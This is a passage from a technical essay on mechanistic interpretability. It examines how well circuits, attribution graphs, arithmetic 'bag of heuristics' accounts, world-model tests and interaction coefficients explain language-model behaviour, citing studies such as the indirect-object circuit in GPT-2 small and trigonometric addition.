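The remaining variance contributes a lot to other tasks. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Similarly, swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when it had to say how long a line was. The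 same swap didn't affect where the model broke lines as it wrote, although that also requires keeping track of their length. Anthropic reports that when the researchers blocked the J-space in general, Claude "still interacted normally" but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

None of these experiments measured what an SAE leaves out, and an SAE may capture the J-space very well. But an SAE could also miss it entirely and still explain 90% of the variance. Tests of grammar, simple facts or fluent continuation might not reveal the omission, because the model can do those tasks without the J-space.

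## Do circuits account for the behaviour they are said to explain?

Circuits made of dictionary latents inherit the dictionary's reconstruction error. Researchers can avoid this error by building circuits from the model's own attention heads and MLPs, which together reproduce its computation exactly. If such a circuit fails to explain part of the behaviour, it leaves out heads or MLPs that contribute to it, or researchers poorly understand the ones it includes.

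A *faithful* circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when researchers ablate everything else. To test whether it is also *complete*, they remove the same components from the circuit and the full model, and check that both still behave alike. A circuit can be faithful but incomplete if it omits backup components that only matter once others are removed.

### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The paper measured performance by the *logit difference*, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name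 scored higher in 99.3% of them.

The team worked backwards from the output. One head at a time, they replaced what the head sent directly to the output with what it would have sent on a similar sentence containing three different names. If the logit difference changed a lot, they included the head in the circuit. They then searched in the same way for heads that influenced the ones they had already found, and ended up with 26 heads in seven classes.

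| Heads | Number | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying when researchers remove the name movers |

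The faithfulness test replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over sentences with the same form but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. The circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's, a faithfulness of 87%.

However, the test left every MLP running. GPT-2 small can still do the task when any one MLP other than the first is removed, but it fails when all the later ones are removed together. The 87% therefore measures the 26 heads and all the MLPs together, and the circuit doesn't explain what the MLPs contribute.

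The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, it should struggle when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. With an extra sentence about John instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. Still, this weakness is a general fact about the model's behaviour that follows from a short account of its parts.

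### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads unexpectedly when they removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to copy the name. The researchers added the eight with the strongest effect to the circuit. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the removal. The other four varied more, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

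The completeness test looks for such surprises systematically. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit and K any set of heads in the circuit. The circuit is complete if

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every K. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the team tried only a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But when the researchers built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's entire logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could usually make no sense of them. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes statistical tests that avoid searching through subsets.

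A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's did. But when the researchers removed random sets of its heads, it did much worse than the full model with the same heads removed.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that dropout isn't necessary. They took a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout and gave it prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less when it had already fallen.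 For middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

The later attention layer acts as a backup, so a circuit that omits it is incomplete. The MLPs' response, however, can be explained without a backup. Suppose a layer adds 10 to a token's score and an MLP then subtracts half of whatever has accumulated. The final score is 5, so removing the layer lowers it by 5 rather than 10, even though the MLP's rule hasn't changed. Some of what looks like repair may therefore have a very short description.

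If two parts are interchangeable, a search that removes parts one at a time can miss both. Researchers can find both by starting from a run on an altered input and restoring the original activations one part at a time. This method fails when the behaviour needs two parts together, because restoring only one has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines the two methods and reports promising scores for faithfulness and completeness.

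### A circuit in a larger model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model far larger than GPT-2 small, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. This is the DeepMind study that Hendrycks and Hiscott count among the field's failures. The ability appears only at scale. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, while the largest version did so 68% of the time.

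Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. Of these components, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive direct contribution to the correct letter's score. When the team copied the outputs of these 45 components from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. So an ability that small models lack can still depend on a small set of parts, at least in its last steps. The team did not try to explain how the model determines which answer is correct.

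The researchers ran into difficulty when they tried to explain what the heads compute. Some heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. The vectors that determine where these heads attend could be reduced to three dimensions without hurting performance, and the researchers guessed that these dimensions encode "nth item in a list". Replacing line breaks with semicolons or dropping the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when the researchers relabelled the answers with random letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to half of the loss.

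It was therefore the change of labels, not layout, that mattered, and it exposed a fault in the description of the heads more than in the list of heads. Lieberum and colleagues think the heads use both a general list position and something specific to the letters A to D. That is messier than they had hoped, but it is still an explanation in terms of parts.

### How much the score depends on the test

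Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, asked how much these scores reflect the circuit and how much the experiment. They listed six choices researchers must make, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and whether to do so at every token. Seven earlier studies had each made a different combination of these choices.

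The indirect-object circuit had a published score of 87%. In a retest that ablated connections instead of whole heads, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, which means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. This result is awkward because this version of the test best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores.

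A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Averaging first gives 1.65 ÷ 2.05, or about 80%. Taking a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (75% + 300%) ÷ 2, or about 188%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gives substantially higher scores. Scores for individual sentences ranged widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single sentences.

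The 13% that the indirect-object circuit seemed to leave unexplained is therefore not a stable quantity. Some of the disagreement, though, is about what the task includes. Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs. In one, a connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input, so ablating it has an effect only if its value is set to zero. Three automated search methods appeared to miss parts of the true circuit because the reference circuit assumed zero ablation, while the methods substituted values from other inputs. When the reference circuit and the methods used the same kind of ablation, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

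### What later benchmarks find

The scores for the indirect-object and Chinchilla circuits date from 2022 to 2024, when researchers mostly scored one circuit at one size. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixed the tasks and the replacement values and tested circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections upwards. If m is the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is

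f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(N) − m(∅)),

where ∅ is the network with everything ablated. They plot f against circuit size and measure the area between the curve and the line f = 1. An area of 0 means that circuits of every size match the full model. A method whose circuits did nothing at any size up to half the model would score 0.75, and random circuits come close to that.

| Task | Models | Best distance | Random circuits |
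|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 4 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.69–0.75 |
| Arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits | 1 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Multiple choice, answer stated in the prompt | 3 | 0.05–0.09 | 0.68–0.74 |
| School science questions, easy (ARC Easy) | 2 | 0.04–0.11 | 0.68–0.74 |
| School science questions, hard (ARC Challenge) | 1 | 0.18 | 0.74 |

If faithfulness rises steadily towards 1, a distance of 0.01 means that a tenth of the connections must achieve a faithfulness of at least about 90%. With a distance of 0.18, even half of the connections are guaranteed to achieve only 64%. So relatively compact circuits exist for the simple tasks, but the evidence for one is weak on the hardest task. Even a compact circuit can contain many connections. A model with 1,000 heads and MLPs has about 500,000 pairs of them, so 1% of its connections might be 5,000, and a circuit of that size can score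 well without anyone understanding what its connections do.

The benchmark also reports the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that do the task better than the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists a method whose indirect-object circuits for Gemma 2 2B score 3.20, meaning that on average they prefer the right name about three times as strongly as the full model does. Circuits like these help to explain why the model succeeds, but they misrepresent what it does because they leave out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2.

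Arad and colleagues reported on an open competition. Successful entries averaged the results of several search methods, or discarded connections whose effect was positive in some samples and negative in others. These entries improved the best distances by about 0.01, on tasks where the distances were already small. None of the listed entries covers ARC Challenge.

All these tests compare two candidate answers, which are a small part of what a model outputs. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) looked for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates a model's full output. In a variety of models, a small subgraph of mostly early-layer nodes could reconstruct the most likely part of the next-token distribution. This is encouraging for explanations of typical behaviour but helps less with rare outputs, where many of the safety concerns lie.

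### Attribution graphs

A circuit for a whole task has to contain every part that any of the prompts uses, but an attribution graph of the kind Ameisen and colleagues build only has to cover one prompt. These graphs are based on a *replacement model*, which uses a cross-layer transcoder in place of the original model's MLPs. On its own, the replacement model is a poor copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues report that, with the largest transcoder, the two models' most likely next tokens matched on only 50% of prompts.

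Error nodes make up the difference on each prompt. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors, which makes every direct effect of one latent on another linear. The input to each latent is then a sum, and each connection in the graph represents one term.

Freezing attention on the Mary and John sentence would hide the effect of the S-inhibition heads, which change where the name mover heads attend. By contrast, the 26-head circuit explains the attention but not the MLPs.

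Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through error nodes. *Graph completeness*, which is unrelated to the completeness test above, is the share of the nodes' input that comes from latents or tokens, weighted by each node's influence. The *replacement score* is the share of paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that avoid error nodes. With the same number of latents, the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for transcoders that each write to a single layer. Graph completeness rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, and the mean path length fell from 3.7 to 2.3.

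The shorter paths could explain most of the gain in the replacement score. Suppose a share c of the input at every step comes from latents or tokens, and the steps are independent. The share of paths with L steps that avoid all error nodes is then c to the power L:

0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40

0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60

This crude model comes close to both reported scores. If path length had fallen while graph completeness stayed at 0.78, the model would predict a score of 0.56. About four fifths of the predicted gain therefore comes from shorter paths, which have fewer steps where an error can occur, and one fifth from smaller errors.

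Whether that counts as progress depends on why the paths are shorter. If several layers only strengthen the same feature, one latent that writes to all of them is a fair summary. But if the model computes B from A and then C from B, a cross-layer latent can produce both B and C directly from A, and the graph then omits the step from B to C. Changing B would change C in the original model, but the graph would predict no effect. Researchers can run that experiment, and it is more informative than either score.

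Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Better transcoders might not raise that share much, because some of the failures presumably come from the frozen attention. Others can now check the estimate. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have worked together to replicate and extend the method.

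### Unfinished circuits, or no compact circuit?

When a circuit scores badly, researchers may have missed parts of a small circuit, or there may be no small circuit to find. Current search methods are too weak for a failed search to prove much. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known indirect-object circuit and tested whether the methods could recover it. Even the best method ranked a true connection above a false one only 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measuring the exact effect of each connection separately gave 28%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when several change together.

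How faithfulness grows with circuit size is better evidence. If a circuit is merely unfinished, adding a few parts should make it match the model, and it should keep matching on new prompts and under the hardest completeness tests. If no compact circuit exists, faithfulness should rise slowly until the circuit includes nearly the whole model, whatever the search method.

It should also climb slowly whichever units the circuit is made of. On arithmetic, the benchmark's best circuits made of connections have a distance of 0.00, while the best made of whole nodes have 0.18. Part of this difference comes from the way components are counted, because including a head counts as including all its outgoing connections. Still, the difference means a slow climb with heads wouldn't rule out a compact circuit made of latents or of pieces of the weights.

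On this evidence, complete circuits for the indirect-object and arithmetic tasks seem possible but have not yet been found. It is still unclear whether the same is true of ARC Challenge. Its questions draw on many different facts, so a single circuit for all of them might have to be large even if the model uses only a few parts to answer each one. Researchers could test this by looking for a separate circuit for each question. If these circuits were small but differed between questions, the behaviour would be a collection of narrow mechanisms. If they were all large, in every kind of unit researchers tried, that would be much stronger evidence for the pessimistic reading than any faithfulness score so far.

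## Do language models compute with many small heuristics?

Arithmetic is the best-studied behaviour that seems to come from many narrow mechanisms. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general method, such as column addition, or a memorised table of answers. The bag is a large, unordered collection of narrow rules that each push the output towards some answers.

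### Finding the arithmetic circuit

Nikankin's team studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 8B represents every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it produces the whole answer in one step.

As in the indirect-object study, the researchers found the circuit by replacing one component's output at a time, here with its output on a prompt with a different answer. Only a few heads mattered, and the most general ones each copied one operand or the operator to the final position. The MLPs in the second half of the network did most of the remaining computation. Linear probes could accurately read the answer at the final position only from layer 16 onwards, which suggests that these MLPs write it there.

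The circuit's faithfulness, measured by the correct answer's score relative to the highest score, averaged 96% over the four operations. Addition, subtraction and division each needed 6 heads, while multiplication needed 20.

The researchers then repeated the replacement on single neurons in the later MLPs. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. That is about 3,200 neurons over 16 layers, and roughly 45% of them were unique to that operation.

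### What the neurons respond to

For each important neuron, the researchers plotted its activation for pairs of operands between 0 and 300. They found simple patterns in many of the plots and sorted the patterns into five types.

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Result from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | First operand is even |
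| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Result has 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | Both operands are equal | In subtraction, pushes towards 0 |
| Multiple results | A division gives one of two to four unrelated numbers | Result is 4, 5 or 7 |

Each neuron also adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Neurons that respond to the result often directly raise the scores of matching answers, while those that respond to only one operand often supply information for later layers.

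In the paper's running example, 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron in layer 24 is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons have to narrow down these 31 candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that a second neuron raises the scores of all numbers ending in 8, a third raises the scores of all numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and each neuron adds one point. Then 158 gets three points and every other number gets at most two, so the three neurons together single out 158 even though none of them does so alone.

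A program assigned the labels. For a rule that covers k prompts, it takes the k prompts on which the neuron is most active, or contributes most to the right answer, and checks whether at least 60% of them fit the rule. It labelled 91% of the important neurons. The test is lenient because up to 40% of a neuron's top prompts can break its rule and the program tries many intervals, remainders and digit patterns. Labelling 91% of the neurons therefore doesn't mean that the labels describe 91% of what those neurons do.

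### What happens without one kind of rule

The team tested the labels by setting all the neurons for one heuristic to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts to which the heuristic applies, and by less on other prompts. The model still got many answers right because other heuristics also contributed to the correct answers, and because some neurons were inactive on many of the prompts their heuristic covers.

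In a stronger test, the researchers used the labels to predict which neurons would matter for each prompt. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. So the labels help identify which neurons a particular calculation depends on.

How much accuracy the rules account for is less clear. The 96% is for a circuit with all the neurons in its MLPs, and even the 3,200 selected neurons include some without labels. Replacing each neuron's activation with what its label predicts would test whether the rules are sufficient, but the ablations only remove or keep real neurons.

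Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong, but their total push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. The neurons' labels show which rules apply to a prompt but not how strongly each one pushes, so the labels alone can't predict the errors.

The researchers also followed the heuristics through the training of Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that were also in the final set supplied on average 79% of the heuristics' contribution to performance. Removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the prompt, brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. The heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier method,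 although the study would have missed one that disappeared before step 23,000.

### Adding numbers on a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more uniform method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and started with how the models represent numbers. The activation for a number a is approximately

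h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a matrix fitted to the activations. This combines a line with four circles, and a line and one circle together make a helix. Each circle works like a dial whose hand makes a full turn every T numbers.

Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum. Take 36 + 59. On the dial with T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees (after removing whole turns) and 59 is at 324. The total is 540 degrees, or 180 after removing a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the dial with T = 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the same procedure gives 342 degrees, the position of 95. The second dial would be enough on its own if it were perfectly accurate, but 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the first.

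Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by inserting its approximation of a number's activation into the model. On addition in GPT-J, this had 86% of the effect of inserting the real activation, compared with 74% for the nine strongest principal components, which use the same number of dimensions. On multiplication by 1.5, the helix had only 66% of the effect, less than the principal components, so the model must also represent numbers in ways that the helix doesn't capture.

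In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 appear to combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for the answers. The researchers also modelled the input of each of the 4,587 most important neurons as a sum of linear and periodic functions of a, b and a + b. When these modelled inputs replaced the real ones, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance. The heuristic labels lack this kind of replacement test. The test also measures the residue, since about a quarter of the performance depends on something the formula omits.

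The largest gap is in the middle of the account. The identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

would let a network calculate the position of a sum from the positions of the two numbers, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this calculation in the model. They also allow that the clock may be one of several methods working together. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for a + b had less causal effect than in the other two models.

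### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, calculates 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths of latents. One estimates the size of the answer, with latents for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a latent for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to one for "ends in 5". Together, the two paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

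The "6 plus 9" latent works like an entry in a lookup table. An intermediate step of this kind is necessary if units only add up their inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose such a unit receives u(a) from the first number and v(b) from the second, and is active when u(a) + v(b) is above zero. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, then

u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) > 0.

These four terms also make up the combined input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the unit must be active for at least one of those as well. A unit for "the sum is 5" therefore can't get its input directly from the two numbers.

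Interventions mostly supported the account. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

The lookup latent is also active outside ordinary sums. In an academic citation, it helped to predict a journal's year of publication from the volume number, 36, and the year before the journal was founded, 1959. Replacing it with the latent for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. Because the same heuristic is used in many contexts, a catalogue of heuristics would need to list it only once. When asked how it had added the numbers, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, but the graph shows a different method.

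### One mechanism at two levels?

These accounts largely agree if we separate how a model represents numbers from what single units do with them. Suppose a neuron is active when its input, cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10), exceeds 0.9. The cosine is 1 if the sum ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron is active exactly when the sum ends in 5. It uses the dial with T = 10 to implement a digit-pattern heuristic. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the last-digit path resembles that dial, while the approximate path resembles the line and the larger dial.

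Some heuristics don't match any of the four periods. Llama 3 8B has a neuron for subtractions whose result is divisible by 8, and 8 is not one of the periods. Anthropic's researchers found latents for numbers that begin with particular digits, and the numbers that begin with 9 (9, 90 to 99, 900 to 999) don't recur at regular intervals. Nikankin's team considers periodic representations only part of a more complex mechanism.

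The main disagreement is about how a model gets from a and b to a + b. If it uses the trigonometric identity, one formula covers every pair of numbers, including pairs that never occurred in training. If it combines lookup entries, each answer depends on the entries that cover it. Claude's lookup latents seem to support the second account, but a transcoder's units can only add and apply a threshold, so they might show a lookup table even if the model itself multiplied.

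Accuracy on larger numbers also suggests that the heuristics have limited coverage. GPT-J solved 80.5% of sums with numbers up to 99 but only 23% in the other study, which used numbers up to 300. The studies' different prompts probably explain some of this gap, but a general method for adding should be more accurate than this on larger numbers.

Later work has not settled the question. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that a wide range of models, including ones that split numbers into tokens differently, have separate groups of neurons for digits in different places, such as tens and units. It concludes that models use structured procedures built from smaller ones, not just heuristics. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites evidence that ablating arithmetic neurons badly damages arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively intact. It investigates whether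 the same neurons handle arithmetic in symbols, text and code.

The main experiments above examine answers that a model gives without writing out intermediate steps. A reasoning model can write out column addition step by step, so its internal heuristics only have to supply small sums and keep track of the current column. The written procedure could be general even if each step relied on a bag of heuristics.

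### Rule lists and world models

A similar question arises for networks that seem to contain a model of some part of the world. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models to predict Othello moves. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal representations to the board without labelled examples, and very similar board features across models. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others, whom Nikankin and colleagues cite, instead interpret OthelloGPT as a bag of heuristics.

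Both accounts could be right. One rule might update a disc's colour when a move traps it from the left, and another might do so when a move traps it from above. Enough such rules would produce a representation of the whole board, which a probe could then read. The important question is whether that representation stays correct for every sequence of moves.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model tracks the state that a sequence leads to. *Sequence compression* measures how consistently the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, as a correct model must. *Sequence distinction* measures whether, when two sequences lead to different states, the model finds the continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

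Checking only whether the next move is legal is a much weaker test. Vafa's team describes a version of Connect Four with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, though it contains no information about the board.

On Othello, a network trained on synthetic games did well on both new tests and one trained on championship games did badly, although the two had scored similarly on older tests. The network trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, it failed immediately, while the network trained on synthetic games still produced nearly perfect games. Whether an Othello network has a coherent model of the board therefore depends on its training data.

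Vafa's team also trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths computed with altered distances, or random walks. The last column of the table shows results when each turn the model proposed had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal turn.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
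|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Without detours, all three models produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. The researchers then reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes. It had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. When they instead added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. The model's errors were therefore not just random mistakes.

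The compression score is strict because it counts any turn to which the model gives a probability above 1% as allowed. The random-walk model scored only 0.50 but still completed 97% of its routes when half its turns were replaced at random. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that avoids such sensitive thresholds. It also warns that a successful probe can wrongly suggest that a world model is sound.

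Later, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and others tested a transformer that had learned to predict planetary orbits very accurately. They trained it a little further to output the force on a planet at each point, reasoning that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should generalize correctly from a few examples. The transformer didn't, and the formula that best described its predicted forces was nonsensical. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that gravitational forces failed to emerge even after training on 20 billion tokens, and describes the reason as unclear.

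These failures show that the expected model is missing or incoherent, but they don't show what the map and orbit networks use instead, so they don't establish that it is a bag of heuristics. They also show that accurate predictions on ordinary inputs are poor evidence of a compact mechanism. A researcher who assumed that the taxi model contained a map would look for something that isn't there, and might mistake the rest of the computation for irreducible complexity.

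### Is a long list an explanation?

A bag of heuristics consists entirely of parts, so it doesn't support the claim that behaviour is irreducible. It does support the more modest worry that the description is long and covers rare inputs unevenly.

There are 90,601 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 300, so a catalogue of 3,200 neurons has about one entry for every 28 addition problems. The catalogue is much shorter than a table of answers but much longer than the school method, which needs 100 one-digit sums and a rule for carrying. It becomes longer still if each entry must include how strongly the neuron pushes towards each answer.

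With the catalogue, we can explain why the model answered 158 and identify which neurons to remove to spoil that answer. It is much less useful for predicting which calculations the model will get wrong. If 158 scores 3.0 and 168 scores 2.9, a small change in one neuron's activation can reverse their order, and we can't predict that from a list of rules without exact strengths. The unexplained residue here comes from small differences between known parts, so finding more parts would not remove it.

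A list of heuristics explains more when something shorter accounts for its entries. The helix partly does this, because its components with periods of 2, 5 and 10 make it easy for neurons to detect even numbers, multiples of 5 and last digits. Someone who knows the representation can therefore predict many of the heuristics. The others, such as detecting multiples of 8, still have to be listed individually.

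Automated interpretability could make long lists much less of an obstacle. Nikankin's team already used a program to classify neurons, although people chose the types of rule. AI agents could also propose new types, including for the 9% of neurons without a label, and check each entry with an ablation. The number of entries would then depend on computing costs rather than on how many a person can read.

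But an agent that is free to invent any rule can find one to fit almost any pattern, so it would have to test its rules on prompts it hadn't used to devise them. Rare inputs are a bigger obstacle. In arithmetic with small numbers, an agent can check every pair of operands, but nobody can list every possible conversation with a language model, so the catalogue may never include a heuristic that is active only in unusual ones.

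A fair test would give an agent the finished catalogue but no access to the model, and ask it to predict which unfamiliar inputs the model gets wrong. Arithmetic would be a good place to start, because researchers can check every answer.

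## How much of a behaviour lies in interactions between parts?

A list of heuristics would be enough to predict a model's answers if the list gave exact strengths and the neurons' effects added together. But the effect of one part can also depend on which others are present. The pessimistic reading of the residue is right only if much of the model's behaviour arises from such interactions. Researchers can test this with a measure that the economist John Harsanyi introduced for bargaining between groups of people. It works for any parts that can be switched on and off.

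### The interaction coefficient

Let v(S) be the network's output when the parts in the set S are present and a neutral value, the *baseline*, replaces each of the others. The *interaction coefficient* of S, also known as its Möbius coefficient or Harsanyi dividend, is the output that remains after subtracting the contributions of all smaller sets:

I(S) = v(S) − v(∅) − the sum of I(T) over all smaller non-empty sets T within S.

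For a single part, this is just the part's effect on its own. For two parts it becomes

I(AB) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅).

*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) equivalently describes the coefficient as the effect of B when A is present minus the effect of B when A is absent. The table shows the calculation for four simple rules.

| Rule | Neither | A only | B only | Both | I(AB) | Change when A is removed from both | Change when A is added to neither |
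|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adder | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Exclusive or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

Under AND, the single effects are 0 and the joint effect is 1. Under OR, each single effect is 1 and the joint effect is −1, which corrects for counting the contribution twice. Ablating only one part of an OR changes nothing, which is why backup heads are easy to miss.

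Any network's output can be written exactly as a sum of coefficients, one for each set of parts, so the number of large coefficients matters more than the existence of the sum. With n parts there are 2ⁿ sets, or 1,048,576 for 20 parts. If most of the coefficients were large and followed no pattern, the interaction would be irreducible in a testable sense, because nobody could predict the effect of a new combination of parts without trying it.

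### Ten words at a time

Most of the measurements concern interactions between parts of the input, such as words. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has published many of them. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 sentences and three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. It considered all 1,024 subsets of 10 chosen words in each sentence, and called an interaction salient if its strength was more than 5% of the strongest interaction's.

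The models averaged 29 to 51 salient interactions on 85% to 90% of the sentences, and 43 to 80 on the rest. The count varied widely between sentences, but most of the 1,024 coefficients were close to zero.

Ren and colleagues also prove that salient interactions must be few if three conditions hold:

- no interaction involves more than a certain number of parts;
- on average, the model becomes more confident as more of the input is visible;
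- confidence doesn't collapse when part of the input is hidden, so that keeping a fraction r of the visible words preserves at least rᵖ of the average confidence, for some constant p.

In the experiments, p was about 0.9 to 1.5. The number of salient interactions of a given size grows roughly as nᵖ at most, much more slowly than the number of possible sets. The bound becomes weak if strong positive and negative interactions nearly cancel. The 85% to 90% figure above is the share of sentences that met the second condition.

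A network's internal parts probably do not meet these conditions. With p = 1.5, a model would have to keep 35% of its confidence, on average, after losing half its attention heads. Nobody trains a model to work with half its heads missing, whereas people often write sentences with missing words.

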